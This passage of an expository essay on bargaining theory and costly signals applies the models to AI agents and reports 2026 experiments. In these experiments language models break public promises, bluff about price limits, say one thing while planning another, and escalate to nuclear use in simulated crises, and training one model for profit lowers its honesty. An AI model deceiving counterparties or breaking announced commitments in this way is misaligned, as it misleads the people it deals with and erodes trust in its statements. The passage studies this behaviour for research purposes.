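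Li concluded that disclosure helps only if it rules out the weakest types. A credit rating, for instance, gets each borrower the terms that the weakest borrower in its band would deserve. The running example requires a little less, because evidence that leaves some doubt about B is enough if it raises A's confidence that B is committed above 75 percent.

Earlier papers, including Halac (2012) and Fahn and Klein (2019), reached the opposite conclusion. They also studied parties with private information and a limited ability to commit, but found that the private information shapes the contract. In their models the parties deal with each other repeatedly, and the value of continuing the relationship makes promises credible. The papers also focus on equilibria that are efficient, or best for the party making the offer, instead of applying the Intuitive Criterion. Li thinks one or the other of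 these differences explains the disagreement. An agent that threatens a single fight is closer to Li's borrower, who deals with the investor only once.

### What language models announce and what they do

Several experiments published in 2026 compared what language models announced with what they did. None of the models was irrevocably bound to anything, so the results show only how reliable their announcements are without a binding commitment.

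*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. The researchers assigned each model a public promise and told it the others' promises, and the model then chose its action in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise. For most models, the written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking one. But the models had not chosen these promises, so breaking them is not quite the same as bluffing.

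In a follow-up, the models made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five play ten rounds of each game. In every round each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often it broke its word depended mostly on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
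| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Cheap talk theory predicts some of this. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so the players have good reason to be honest with each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, and each wants the others to order the cheap meal while it orders the expensive one. Where the models broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan when it made them. Not all broken announcements were self-serving. When Llama models played the Diner's Dilemma among themselves, they mostly announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one.

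The models also differed in how far they believed each other. Llama behaved as if other models' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did not. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama among four Claudes earned an average of 0.02 per round, and the Claudes earned 2.62. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they still ordered the expensive meal but announced it truthfully, though the announcements no longer affected what anyone did. Their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale.

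Bargaining over a price is closer to the running example, because each side has a limit it can lie about. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over cheap goods as both buyer and seller. In some trials one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. Another model scored the informed side's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4. The averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. On a similar scale for credulity, the uninformed side averaged 2.3 to 2.7, between weighing the other side's claims critically and tending to trust them.

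The misleading talk gained the informed side very little, and the uninformed side got the better price. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer that did not know the seller's limit took about 70 percent of the gains from the deal. Across the models, uninformed agents opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time, while informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to committing to a tough position. Most of the effect came from the offers, not the messages. When the researchers removed the messages in trials with GPT-5.2, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, but uninformed sellers kept most of theirs.

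Training can make a model's statements less reliable. The same researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit from bargaining. They did not reward deception, but the model's honesty score fell by 0.35 points when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. Lying may not be necessary for good results, however. In *PieArena* (2026), Grok-4 negotiated competitively with a lie rate of about 11 percent, compared with about 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

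Some broken agreements involve no bluff. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports 720 games in which pairs of models talked about how to share resources and then each submitted a purchase. In 17.1 percent of the rounds, a model abandoned an agreement. Sometimes it did so because it had noticed a more profitable option, but sometimes it had apparently lost track of the agreement and worked out a new plan in its private reasoning without mentioning the one it had just proposed. When one pair of models could see each other's projects in full, the rate fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. So even a rival who knows exactly what such an agent wants cannot rely on it to keep an agreement. Talk still helped in these games, and where the two sides' goals conflicted most, it raised their joint results from 18 to 63 percent of the best possible total.

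The experiment closest to Fearon's subject is a set of simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

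Signals matched actions about 70 percent of the time overall. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 50 percent for Gemini. The models' ratings of one another's credibility broadly followed these rates. Rivals rated the recent signals of Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible about half the time, and Gemini's only 21 percent of the time.

These averages hid a more important difference between Claude's mild actions and its stronger ones. When Claude took a mild action (below 200 on the scale), it had announced that action 84 percent of the time and threatened something worse 13 percent of the time. When it took an action between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its rivals could see this in their record of past turns, but they did not adapt. Someone watching only for bluffs would have missed the cases where Claude did more than it had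 announced.

GPT-5.2 surprised its rivals in a different way. In games without a deadline it was restrained, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, partly because its rivals expected the restraint to continue. In one of these games, against Gemini, it signalled a step at 350 on the second-to-last turn but took one at only 80. On the last turn it signalled a campaign of nuclear strikes, at 725, and chose that. (A random accident, part of the simulation, turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.) Both sides moved at the same time, so Gemini had to predict the move from GPT-5.2's record. It predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not doing what it said.

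The exact figures may not mean much outside the simulation, because there were only 21 games and Payne had partly written the leaders' personalities into the prompts. It is also unclear how well the models represent an opponent that might back down. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but in 329 turns none chose any of the eight options involving a concession.

Being believed did not reliably prevent escalation. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the side making the threat had already shown that it would follow through.

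## Signals that cost something to send

Talk changes nothing in Fearon's model because it has no cost. If B's announcement is costly to make, A may learn something from it. Fearon listed five common ways states take on such costs: they build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliance treaties, support troops in a foreign country, or expose their leaders to political trouble at home if the announcement proves false. Such an act is a costly signal if its cost would deter an agent with less resolve.

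The sender must therefore give up less than a resolved agent gains when its rival believes it, but more than a bluffer gains. Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, built a game with this property for a set of experiments. One player threatens to fight over a prize, and the other either stays out or confronts the threatener. A resolved threatener always fights if confronted, and gets 10 points if the other player stays out and 4 if not. An unresolved threatener never fights, and gets 3 points if the other player stays out and 2 if not. Persuading the other player to stay out is worth 6 points to a resolved threatener but only 1 to an unresolved one. If the threatener must give up 2 points to send a threat, only a resolved one can gain by sending it, so the other player should believe it.

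### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front that can't be recovered, for example on mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie hands by making a commitment that is costly only if the leader later backs down. Schelling's house buyer tied his hands by betting that he wouldn't pay more than a certain price.

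The usual example of tying hands in politics is audience costs, the penalty that voters or other domestic groups impose on a leader who makes a public threat and fails to carry it out. According to Özyurt (2014), the conventional view, which comes from Fearon's work, is that a leader with higher audience costs has the upper hand in a crisis because they are less likely to bluff. The historical support is thin. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

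In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, so anyone who sends one carries out the threat if challenged. Leaders also do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Real signals often mix the two. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects and found that bluffing then becomes possible.

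### Burning money

Suppose that, in the running example, B can publicly burn some money before A makes its offer. Convincing A that B is committed raises B's payoff from 30 dollars to 60 whether B is committed or flexible, so any amount worth burning for one type is also worth burning for the other. At exactly 30 dollars, a flexible B might not burn the money, but a committed B that did would finish with 30, the same as it would have got from the fight.

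A lower price can prevent some fights, but it wastes as much as it saves. Take the earlier group of 30 committed and 30 flexible Bs, and suppose a claim of commitment now costs 15 dollars. All the committed Bs pay, and so do 10 of the flexible ones. A B that has paid is then 75 percent likely to be committed, which leaves A indifferent, so A can concede half the time. Every B that pays has an equal chance of getting 60 or 30 dollars, so it averages 30 after the 15-dollar payment, the same as a B that doesn't pay. The number of fights falls from 30 to 15, which saves 600 dollars, but 40 Bs have wasted 15 dollars each, which also comes to 600.

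### Posting a bond

Now suppose B can leave a bond with a third party and will forfeit it by accepting less than 60 dollars. If A offers 30, a flexible B that accepts will have less than 30 left after losing the bond. It would do better to fight. To settle with a flexible B, A has to add the size of the bond to its offer, so calling becomes less profitable:

| Size of bond | Least a flexible B will accept | What A keeps if B accepts it | A concedes if the probability that B is committed is above |
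|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 55 | 45 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

At even odds, any bond above 20 dollars makes A concede. Posting it costs B nothing if A concedes, so both kinds of B will post it, and A learns nothing about which kind it faces. The bond makes the flexible B resolved, but it doesn't reveal that the committed B already was. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up confusion between commitment and signalling by distinguishing tying hands, a form of commitment, from sinking costs, a form of signalling.

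A committed B still benefits, because with a large enough bond A no longer cares whether B was committed to begin with, and B gets 60 dollars instead of a fight. But the bond doesn't prove the original commitment, and it makes some agents fight when they would otherwise have settled.

That is harmless only if A is sure to give in. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that A minds fighting very little and expects 45 dollars from it. This tougher A would rather fight than keep 40. A flexible B with a 30-dollar bond then gets 60 dollars four times out of five and fights the fifth time, averaging 54 dollars. Without the bond, B would have got only 30 dollars but would never have fought, which is the trade-off Fearon found.

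Preparing for a fight can also create resolve. Quek's 2020 paper adds two categories to Fearon's. The sender incurs installment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, over time whatever happens. The sender incurs reducible costs in advance but can offset them by carrying out the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Such preparations would do little to win battles, but they would make a war less harmful to the United States. According to Quek, the report was among the key intelligence Khrushchev received just before he proposed a settlement.

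In the running example, B could pay a deposit of 25 dollars that it would recover only by fighting. Like a 25-dollar bond, this would make a flexible B refuse anything below 55, and at even odds A would concede. But B would lose the deposit when A concedes, so it would finish with 35 dollars instead of the 60 it would have with the bond.

### When the committed agent fears a fight as much as the bluffer

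Many informative signals work by creating a real risk of war. A leader who mobilises troops and stakes their reputation on the outcome may end up in a war that nobody wanted. Fearon argued that the act is informative because a state with high resolve is less afraid of taking that risk. The same risk means that costly signals don't generally remove the danger of war by miscalculation, and may even increase it.

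This argument depends on where the resolve comes from. Suppose B takes an action with a 20 percent chance of accidentally starting a fight, and if no fight starts, A will concede 60 dollars. A flexible B expects 30 dollars from a fight, so the risk costs it 6 dollars on average. A B whose cost of fighting is only 5 dollars expects 45 dollars from a fight, so the same risk costs it 3 dollars. If resolve means having a low cost of fighting, taking the risk is evidence of resolve.

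In the running example, a fight is as bad for a committed B as for a flexible one, so the risk costs either of them 6 dollars. A therefore learns nothing about B's policy from its willingness to take the risk. If a fight were worth only 20 dollars to the committed B, the risk would cost it 8 dollars, and it would have more reason than a bluffer to be careful. If A expected resolved agents to be bold, it could easily mistake this caution for weakness.

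Burning money does separate the two in one case, for almost the opposite of Fearon's reason. If a flexible B could hold out for an even split after A calls, it would gain only 10 dollars by convincing A that it was committed. A committed B would still gain 30, because it has to fight if A calls. If each could burn 15 dollars, only the committed B would find this worthwhile, and it would come out with 45.

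### How people send and read costly signals

Quek's 2013 experiments tested sunk costs using the game with the 2-point threat. In the online experiment, 339 American adults played once, after Quek excluded people who had misunderstood the rules. In the laboratory, 64 MIT students played three rounds.

As predicted, resolved threateners were more likely than unresolved ones to pay for the costly threat. Online, 30 percent of resolved threateners paid, compared with 11 percent of unresolved ones. In the laboratory, the figures were 49 and 10 percent. Most resolved threateners still chose the free threat, perhaps because they doubted that paying would help.

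If so, they had a point. Online, 55 percent of receivers stayed out after a costly threat and 51 percent after a free one. In the laboratory, the figures were 71 and 56 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The online receivers were ignoring useful evidence. Quek had matched them with threats from an earlier session, in which 9 of 15 resolved players and 3 of 15 unresolved ones had paid. Three quarters of the costly threats were therefore genuine, and confronting one earned an average of 4 points, while staying out earned 6. The receivers did not know these proportions, but they knew the payoffs and could have worked out who would want to pay.

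Quek also hid the threateners' payoffs from a separate group of receivers, so they could not reason about who would find the signal worth sending. These receivers responded to the signal at least as much as the others did. Among them, 62 percent stayed out after a costly threat and 45 percent after a free one, a difference just short of significance. Any effect costly signals have on people may therefore not come from the reasoning in the theory.

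In a survey, 210 Americans read about a country that had mobilised its army and threatened war over a territory. They rated the threat about equally credible whether the mobilisation was described as "very costly" or "not very costly", at 5.00 and 5.23 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6. Another 425 people also read how costly a war would be for the country, and their ratings averaged around 5.4 when that cost was low and 4.6 when it was high. People were judging the threat by the country's preferences, which don't predict what it will do if it is bound by a policy.

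Larger costs may work better. In December 2017 Quek gave 1,707 American adults a similar story about a territorial dispute, in which the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each person read about only one kind of cost and rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
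| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small sunk costs, tied hands and installments did no better than a free threat. Fearon had suggested this might happen because a sender that could have paid more but chose not to may be showing that its resolve is limited. Only reducible costs helped even when small. The rows are hard to compare because the scores for a free threat differ by more than a point depending on how Quek worded it.

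Political leaders may read such signals much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) report a survey experiment with decision makers from the Israeli parliament. Hand-tying and sunk-cost signals both affected how these decision makers and the public judged a state's resolve.

People can also trust a message too much because it took effort to send. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), recipients trusted promises more often when sending them had taken more effort, but the senders of those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not believe they were more trustworthy either. Given this result and Quek's games, it is risky to assume that a signal will persuade people in proportion to what it reveals.

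### What costs a software agent anything

Most work on costly signals in AI concerns what governments and companies can do. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four kinds of cost to AI policy. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test AI models, or incur sunk costs by investing in testing facilities. Long-running verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres are installment costs. For reducible costs, CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models. In all these cases, people and institutions send the signals and bear the costs, and their reputations and budgets outlast any one dispute.

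Burning money deters bluffing only if whoever decides to bluff minds losing the money, which is less clear when an AI agent negotiates by itself. If the owner decides, burning the owner's money works as it does for anyone else. But if the agent decides, and its training has given it little reason to conserve the owner's money, it may burn 30 dollars to support a bluff without giving up anything it values. To interpret the signal, a rival would have to know what the agent is trying to protect, which is also private information.

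Copying an agent makes burned money a less reliable signal. Suppose an owner runs ten copies of an agent in ten separate disputes like the running example, and the rivals all treat money burned by one copy as evidence about the rest. Burning 40 dollars once could then gain 300 dollars, so an amount large enough to deter a bluff in one dispute would no longer deter it. The rivals could insist that each copy pay separately, but that would bring back the original problem, in which bluffers and committed agents gain the same amount. Effort is an even weaker signal, because a long, careful letter takes a person hours, while a language model can write thousands of them for very little money.

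Audience costs require an audience that remembers who backed down and can punish them. An agent that its owner can reset, or restart under another name, may no longer be linked to its record. Fearon pointed out that this kind of signal also assumes a leader who acts on behalf of someone else, because a perfectly secure leader has no audience to fear. An AI agent usually acts for someone else, but its owner may be pleased when it drops a failed bluff and takes the settlement. In that case, the relevant audience is the owner's customers, partners or voters, and only if they hold the owner responsible for what the agent said.

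A bond avoids some of these difficulties, since the money is at stake whichever copy is negotiating. But the owner can secretly promise to cover the loss. If the owner will refund 25 dollars of a forfeited 30-dollar bond, the bond commits the agent only as much as a 5-dollar bond would, and at even odds A should call. Unless A can rule out such a deal, it may concede to a bluff because it doesn't know about the refund, or fight an agent that really is bound because it suspects a refund that doesn't exist.

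An owner can also use the machine to prevent itself from backing down. Reiter lists giving computers the ability to start wars among the Cold War methods that grew out of Schelling's ideas. It does not matter whether the computer minds a war, as long as the owner cannot switch it off in time and the rival knows that.

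## Holding out when either side may be committed

So far, only B could be committed, and a committed B fought as soon as A refused its demand. In many disputes, though, either side might be committed, neither can make a final offer, and both can wait. Abreu and Gul (2000) built the standard model of such standoffs in *Bargaining and Reputation*.

Two agents are dividing 100 dollars. Each is either flexible or committed to a fixed demand. The two demands add up to more than 100 dollars, so the agents can agree only if one gives way. Holding out leads to delay rather than a fight. A settlement is worth less to both sides the later it comes, and if neither ever gives way, both get nothing.

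### Why flexible agents imitate committed ones

A flexible agent is unwise to admit that it is flexible and propose a compromise. The game theorist Roger Myerson showed why in 1991, and *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains his argument. Suppose B knows that A is flexible, but A thinks B might be committed to demanding 60 dollars. A has a reason to hold out only if it expects B to drop the demand soon. Each time B doesn't, A becomes more confident that B is committed, so A will give in by some latest date. Shortly before that date, even a flexible B will keep its demand, because it can collect 60 dollars by waiting a moment longer. A can work this out, so it has no reason to wait that long. The same reasoning rules out waiting until slightly earlier, and so on back to the start. If the two can exchange offers quickly enough, A gives B the 60 dollars almost immediately,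 even if B is very unlikely to be committed.

A does much better in the one-shot example because a flexible B backs down there when A calls. When a refusal only leads to more waiting, a flexible B can wait too.

If either side may be committed, neither wants to be the first to reveal that it isn't. Abreu and Gul proved that when both sides can make frequent offers, revealing flexibility amounts to conceding the rival's whole demand. After making its demand, a flexible agent therefore only has to decide when to concede. This holds regardless of the order in which the two sides make offers.

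### How long each side holds out

Suppose both sides demand 60 dollars, each has a 10 percent chance of being committed, and both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A flexible agent can concede now and take 40 dollars. Waiting costs it 10 percent of that, or 4 dollars per unit of time. If its rival concedes first, it gets 60 dollars, a gain of 20. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the rival concedes at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2, per unit of time, which is about a 0.2 percent chance in any hundredth of a time unit.

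In equilibrium both sides concede at exactly this rate. If one side conceded faster, a flexible rival would prefer to keep waiting, and if it conceded more slowly, a flexible rival would give up at once. With demands written as shares of the prize, the general formula is:

concession rate = rival's discount rate × (1 − own demand) / (sum of the two demands − 1)

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2. An agent's own impatience does not appear in the formula, because its concession rate has to keep its rival indifferent.

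Only flexible agents concede, so an agent looks more committed the longer it holds out. The probability that it is committed starts at 10 percent and grows exponentially at the concession rate:

| Time | Chance that a given rival has conceded | Chance that a rival still holding out is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 63% | 27% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 74% |
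| 11.5 | 90% | 100% |

The process ends at time −ln(prior) / concession rate, where the prior is the initial probability of commitment. Here that is 2.3 / 0.2, or about 11.5 time units, by which point every flexible agent has conceded. The two sides must become certain of each other's commitment at the same moment. If A became certain first, a flexible A would concede at that moment. A flexible B would expect this and stop conceding just beforehand, and A would then no longer be willing to wait.

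A flexible agent expects 40 dollars from the standoff, because it could take 40 at the start and waiting is worth no more on average. An even split would have given it 50. A committed agent averages slightly less, about 38.70, because it can't settle for 40 even after any flexible rival would have conceded.

Two committed agents meet in one standoff in a hundred, and they never agree. These standoffs account for only 1 dollar of the average loss of about 20 dollars per pair. Delay causes the rest. Pairs in which both sides are bluffing account for about 14 dollars of the total.

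The loss does not shrink when both sides are more patient. If both discount rates fall to 0.05, each side concedes half as fast, the standoff can last 23 time units instead of 11.5, and a flexible agent still expects 40 dollars. In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado adapts the model to war and finds a similar effect, in which pauses in the fighting make wars longer by reducing the pressure to concede. In Ramos-Mercado's data on wars since the 1820s, negotiations that coincided with a pause in major battles tended to precede more fighting. But wars that are hard to end may also attract more ceasefires, and Ramos-Mercado acknowledges that the correlation alone does not show which causes which.

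### When one side is more likely to be committed

Suppose B has a 20 percent chance of being committed, while A's chance is still 10 percent. If both conceded at the usual rate from the start, A would become certain about B after about 8 time units, but B would not become certain about A until 11.5. To close the gap, a flexible A must sometimes concede immediately. Overall, A concedes at the start half the time, so an A still holding out after the first moment is also 20 percent likely to be committed.

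A flexible B then gets 60 dollars half the time and otherwise expects 40, for an average of 50. A flexible A still expects 40. A committed B also benefits, averaging about 48 dollars instead of 39. In the one-shot example, the same rise in A's estimate would not help a committed B.

Looking committed can be less useful to an agent that has several disputes at once. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player bargaining with two opponents who can see each other's disputes. The central player is either committed in both disputes or flexible in both, so conceding to one opponent reveals that it would concede to the other. It never does better than it would if the disputes were separate, and it does worse if its initial chance of being committed lies between those of its opponents. In that case, the opponent that initially looked more committed also does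 worse, while the other does better.

The weaker opponent gains because the stronger one can wait at first, leaving the central player to bargain with the weaker one alone. In equilibrium the central player makes more of the immediate concessions, even to the weaker opponent, although a flexible central player would seem to have more reason to hold out, since conceding would lose both disputes. The probabilities of commitment must still reach the right balance before all three can start conceding at the usual rate. An owner who runs copies of one negotiating agent in several disputes could be in the same position if the rivals can watch each other's negotiations and know that the copies share a policy.

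### Whether the loss disappears when commitment is rare

In the symmetric example, making committed agents rarer does not reduce the waste for flexible agents. Even if only one agent in a thousand is committed, flexible agents can hold out for up to about 35 time units, and each still expects 40 dollars. The concession rate depends on the demands and the discount rates but not on the prior probability that an agent is committed.

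The loss can disappear if the two sides make different demands. Suppose A demands 50 dollars and B demands 60, and each is equally likely to be committed. By the formula, A concedes at a rate of 0.5 and B at 0.4. If both hold out, the probability that A is committed therefore grows faster than the probability that B is, so B must sometimes concede at the start to make up the difference.

The rarer commitment is, the longer it takes to establish, and the further B would fall behind. B concedes at the start 37 percent of the time when the prior probability of commitment is 10 percent, 75 percent of the time when it is one in a thousand, and 94 percent of the time when it is one in a million. Across these three cases, the average payoff to a flexible A rises from $43.70 to $47.50 to $49.40, while a flexible B expects $50 in each. A does better in all three than it would by demanding $60.

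When commitment is rare, flexible agents have more reason to imitate committed agents with modest demands, as long as some such agents exist. Abreu and Gul proved that the loss from delay becomes negligible as the probability of commitment on each side approaches zero, provided that the two probabilities shrink at similar rates and committed agents' possible demands cover a fine enough range. Each flexible agent's share approaches its rival's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If they are dividing 100 dollars, equally patient agents get 50 dollars each, while an agent whose rival is twice as impatient gets about 67.

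Even a coarse range of demands is usually enough to prevent lasting delay, because delay persists only if two demands happen to produce equal concession rates, as they do in the symmetric example. The economists Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found the same lasting loss in their own symmetric model, in which flexible agents imitate the smallest available demand above half.

### When committed agents choose their own demands

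In Abreu and Gul's model, a committed agent does not choose its demand. But people who bind themselves, or who build an agent that cannot back down, can usually choose the demand. The results then depend on whether they know, when they choose it, that they will be bound.

In Shinsuke Kambe's model, bargainers learn only after making a demand whether they are committed to it. They choose demands that add up to exactly the amount being divided and agree immediately, even if they are quite likely to become committed. Two equally patient bargainers with the same chance of becoming committed each ask for half.

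*Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) studies agents that already know whether they are committed when both sides announce their demands. This makes many outcomes possible. In one example, where each agent has a 10 percent prior probability of being committed, both kinds of agent demand either a third or four fifths of the prize, which is about 33 or 80 dollars in the 100-dollar dispute. Flexible agents ask for 80 dollars 62 percent of the time, and committed agents do so 77 percent of the time. Two agents that ask for 33 agree at once and get 50 each. When one asks for 33 and the other for 80, the one asking for 80 concedes immediately about 72 percent of the time. Flexible agents average about 37 dollars and committed ones 36.

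A flexible agent that asked for 50 dollars instead would get only 34 on average. Its rival would take the unexpected demand as a sign of flexibility, and a rival that had asked for 80 would refuse to concede. The agents stay in a wasteful arrangement because departing from it looks weak. Sanktjohanser proved that when commitment is rare, arrangements like this can give each side any average payoff between nothing and half the prize. When almost everyone is committed, symmetric outcomes approach either immediate agreement on an even split or delays so long that both sides get almost nothing.

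Committed agents can also ask for less than flexible ones. In another of Sanktjohanser's examples, half of all agents are committed and ask for 33 dollars, while the flexible ones ask for 80. A flexible agent that meets a committed one concedes immediately. Committed agents ask for less because they cannot back down if the demands clash. In this example, delay occurs only when both agents are flexible, so a long standoff shows that neither is committed, the opposite of what it shows in Abreu and Gul's model.

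These results rely on agents drawing extreme conclusions from unexpected demands. If an agent must allow some chance that any unexpected demand came from a committed rival, the only symmetric outcome in which both types make the same demands is an even split. Sanktjohanser also considered adding agents that are bound to ask for exactly half. With these agents included, the outcomes in which both types make the same demands also approach an even split as every kind of commitment becomes rare.

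### When fighting is better than conceding

Imitating a committed side helps only if the rival, once convinced, would rather concede than walk away. In the running example, where a fight is worth 30 dollars to each side, a convinced rival would concede to a demand for 60 dollars but not to a demand for 75.

Compte and Jehiel analysed demands so large that a rival who believed the commitment was real would walk away and fight. They found that flexible agents don't pretend to be committed in this case, because succeeding would drive the rival away. Two flexible agents instead reveal themselves and make the deal they would have made if each had known the other was flexible, which is 50 dollars each if they are equally patient. If a tenth of agents are committed to demanding 75 dollars, a flexible agent averages about 48, because it gets 50 from other flexible agents and 30 from fighting committed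 ones. This is more than the 40 dollars it expects when committed agents demand only 60, but committed agents always end up in a fight.

When demands are small enough that flexible agents gain by imitating committed ones, a mediator can shorten some standoffs. Fanning studied a mediator who privately asks both sides whether they would accept a deal and announces it only if both say yes. For this to help, the mediator must sometimes stay silent even when both have agreed. Otherwise a flexible agent that had accepted would infer from silence that its rival was committed, and would concede. Flexible rivals would then refuse the deal to win that concession.

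### Bargaining against people and computers

In a 2015 paper also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Both bargainers announced a demand at the same time. If the demands clashed, either bargainer could then concede at any moment, but neither could change their demand. In some sessions, participants could not tell whether they faced another person or a computer that would never back down. In a control treatment, participants always faced other people.

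Participants made the computer's demand more often when their rivals might have mistaken them for a computer. They seem to have understood the advantage of imitating a committed agent. Others opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with the computer's. But many still asked for an even split, and standoffs lasted longer than the model predicts. One possible reason, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest, is that people behave as if stubborn opponents were more common than they were in the experiment.

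A later experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, let participants walk away. As Compte and Jehiel predicted, participants imitated the computer's aggressive demands less often. But bargaining did not become more efficient, because participants walked away too often.

In a study of eBay haggling by Backus and colleagues, cited by Sanktjohanser, only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many ended with no deal after a delay. These failures are not clear evidence of commitment, because some buyers and sellers may have had no price that suited both.

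### Can private information explain long wars?

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information explains prolonged wars poorly. If two sides fight because they are unsure of each other's strength or resolve, they should stop once they have learned enough from the fighting. Fearon had made a similar point about civil wars, in which the two sides usually understand each other quite well after a few years. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Wars between states are usually shorter; the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average.

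The strength of the objection depends on what the sides are unsure about. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) modelled a government that makes offers to a rebel group while fighting it. If the government is unsure only about the rebels' cost of fighting, the length of the war shrinks toward zero as offers become more frequent. The reason is close to Myerson's. The government can't stop itself from quickly making a better offer after a refusal, so the rebels wait for it.

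If the government is unsure about the rebels' military strength, the war can last for years. The government doesn't want to give weak rebels terms that only strong ones could have won, so it may keep fighting until it learns from the results which kind it faces. When the government can also go back to war after the rebels accept a deal, the two sides may go for long periods without a serious offer and then suddenly settle. Fearon and Jin think this pattern matches the history of war better than a steady exchange of offers does.

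Doubts about commitment can prolong a conflict even if both sides know how strong the other is. Ramos-Mercado estimates that in about a quarter of wars, one side had at least ten times the military capacity of the other. The weaker sides in these wars probably did not all misjudge their chances of victory. In Ramos-Mercado's model, the weaker side fights because refusing to concede for a long time may convince a stronger enemy that it will never give up.

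Powell's objection still applies to Abreu and Gul's model, in which flexible agents can hold out only for a limited time. Refusals reveal information, just as battles do, and in the symmetric example they remove all doubt after 11.5 time units. A flexible agent facing a committed one will have conceded by then, so private information can explain delay only up to that point.

If both agents are committed, each knows by 11.5 time units that the other will never concede, but the standoff continues anyway. Powell criticised the usual models for leaving out enemies that would fight even if they knew everything about each other. His example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

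Britain fought Hitler because it preferred war to the concessions that would have satisfied him. Two committed agents that are each bound to demand 60 of 100 dollars keep fighting because neither can accept 50, though both would be better off with it. Even if they had known about each other's commitments from the start, there would have been no deal that both could accept.

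## What agents could gain by reading each other's code

In the running example, a committed B cannot reliably prove its commitment by talking or burning money. A software agent may also be able to let its rival read the code that decides what it will do. Clifton gives this as a reason for optimism about conflict between very capable AI systems. They could hand over copies of themselves for the other side to study until it understood their commitments. They could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Taken to its limit, the argument implies that such agents would never fight, because they could learn by inspection whatever a fight would have taught them.

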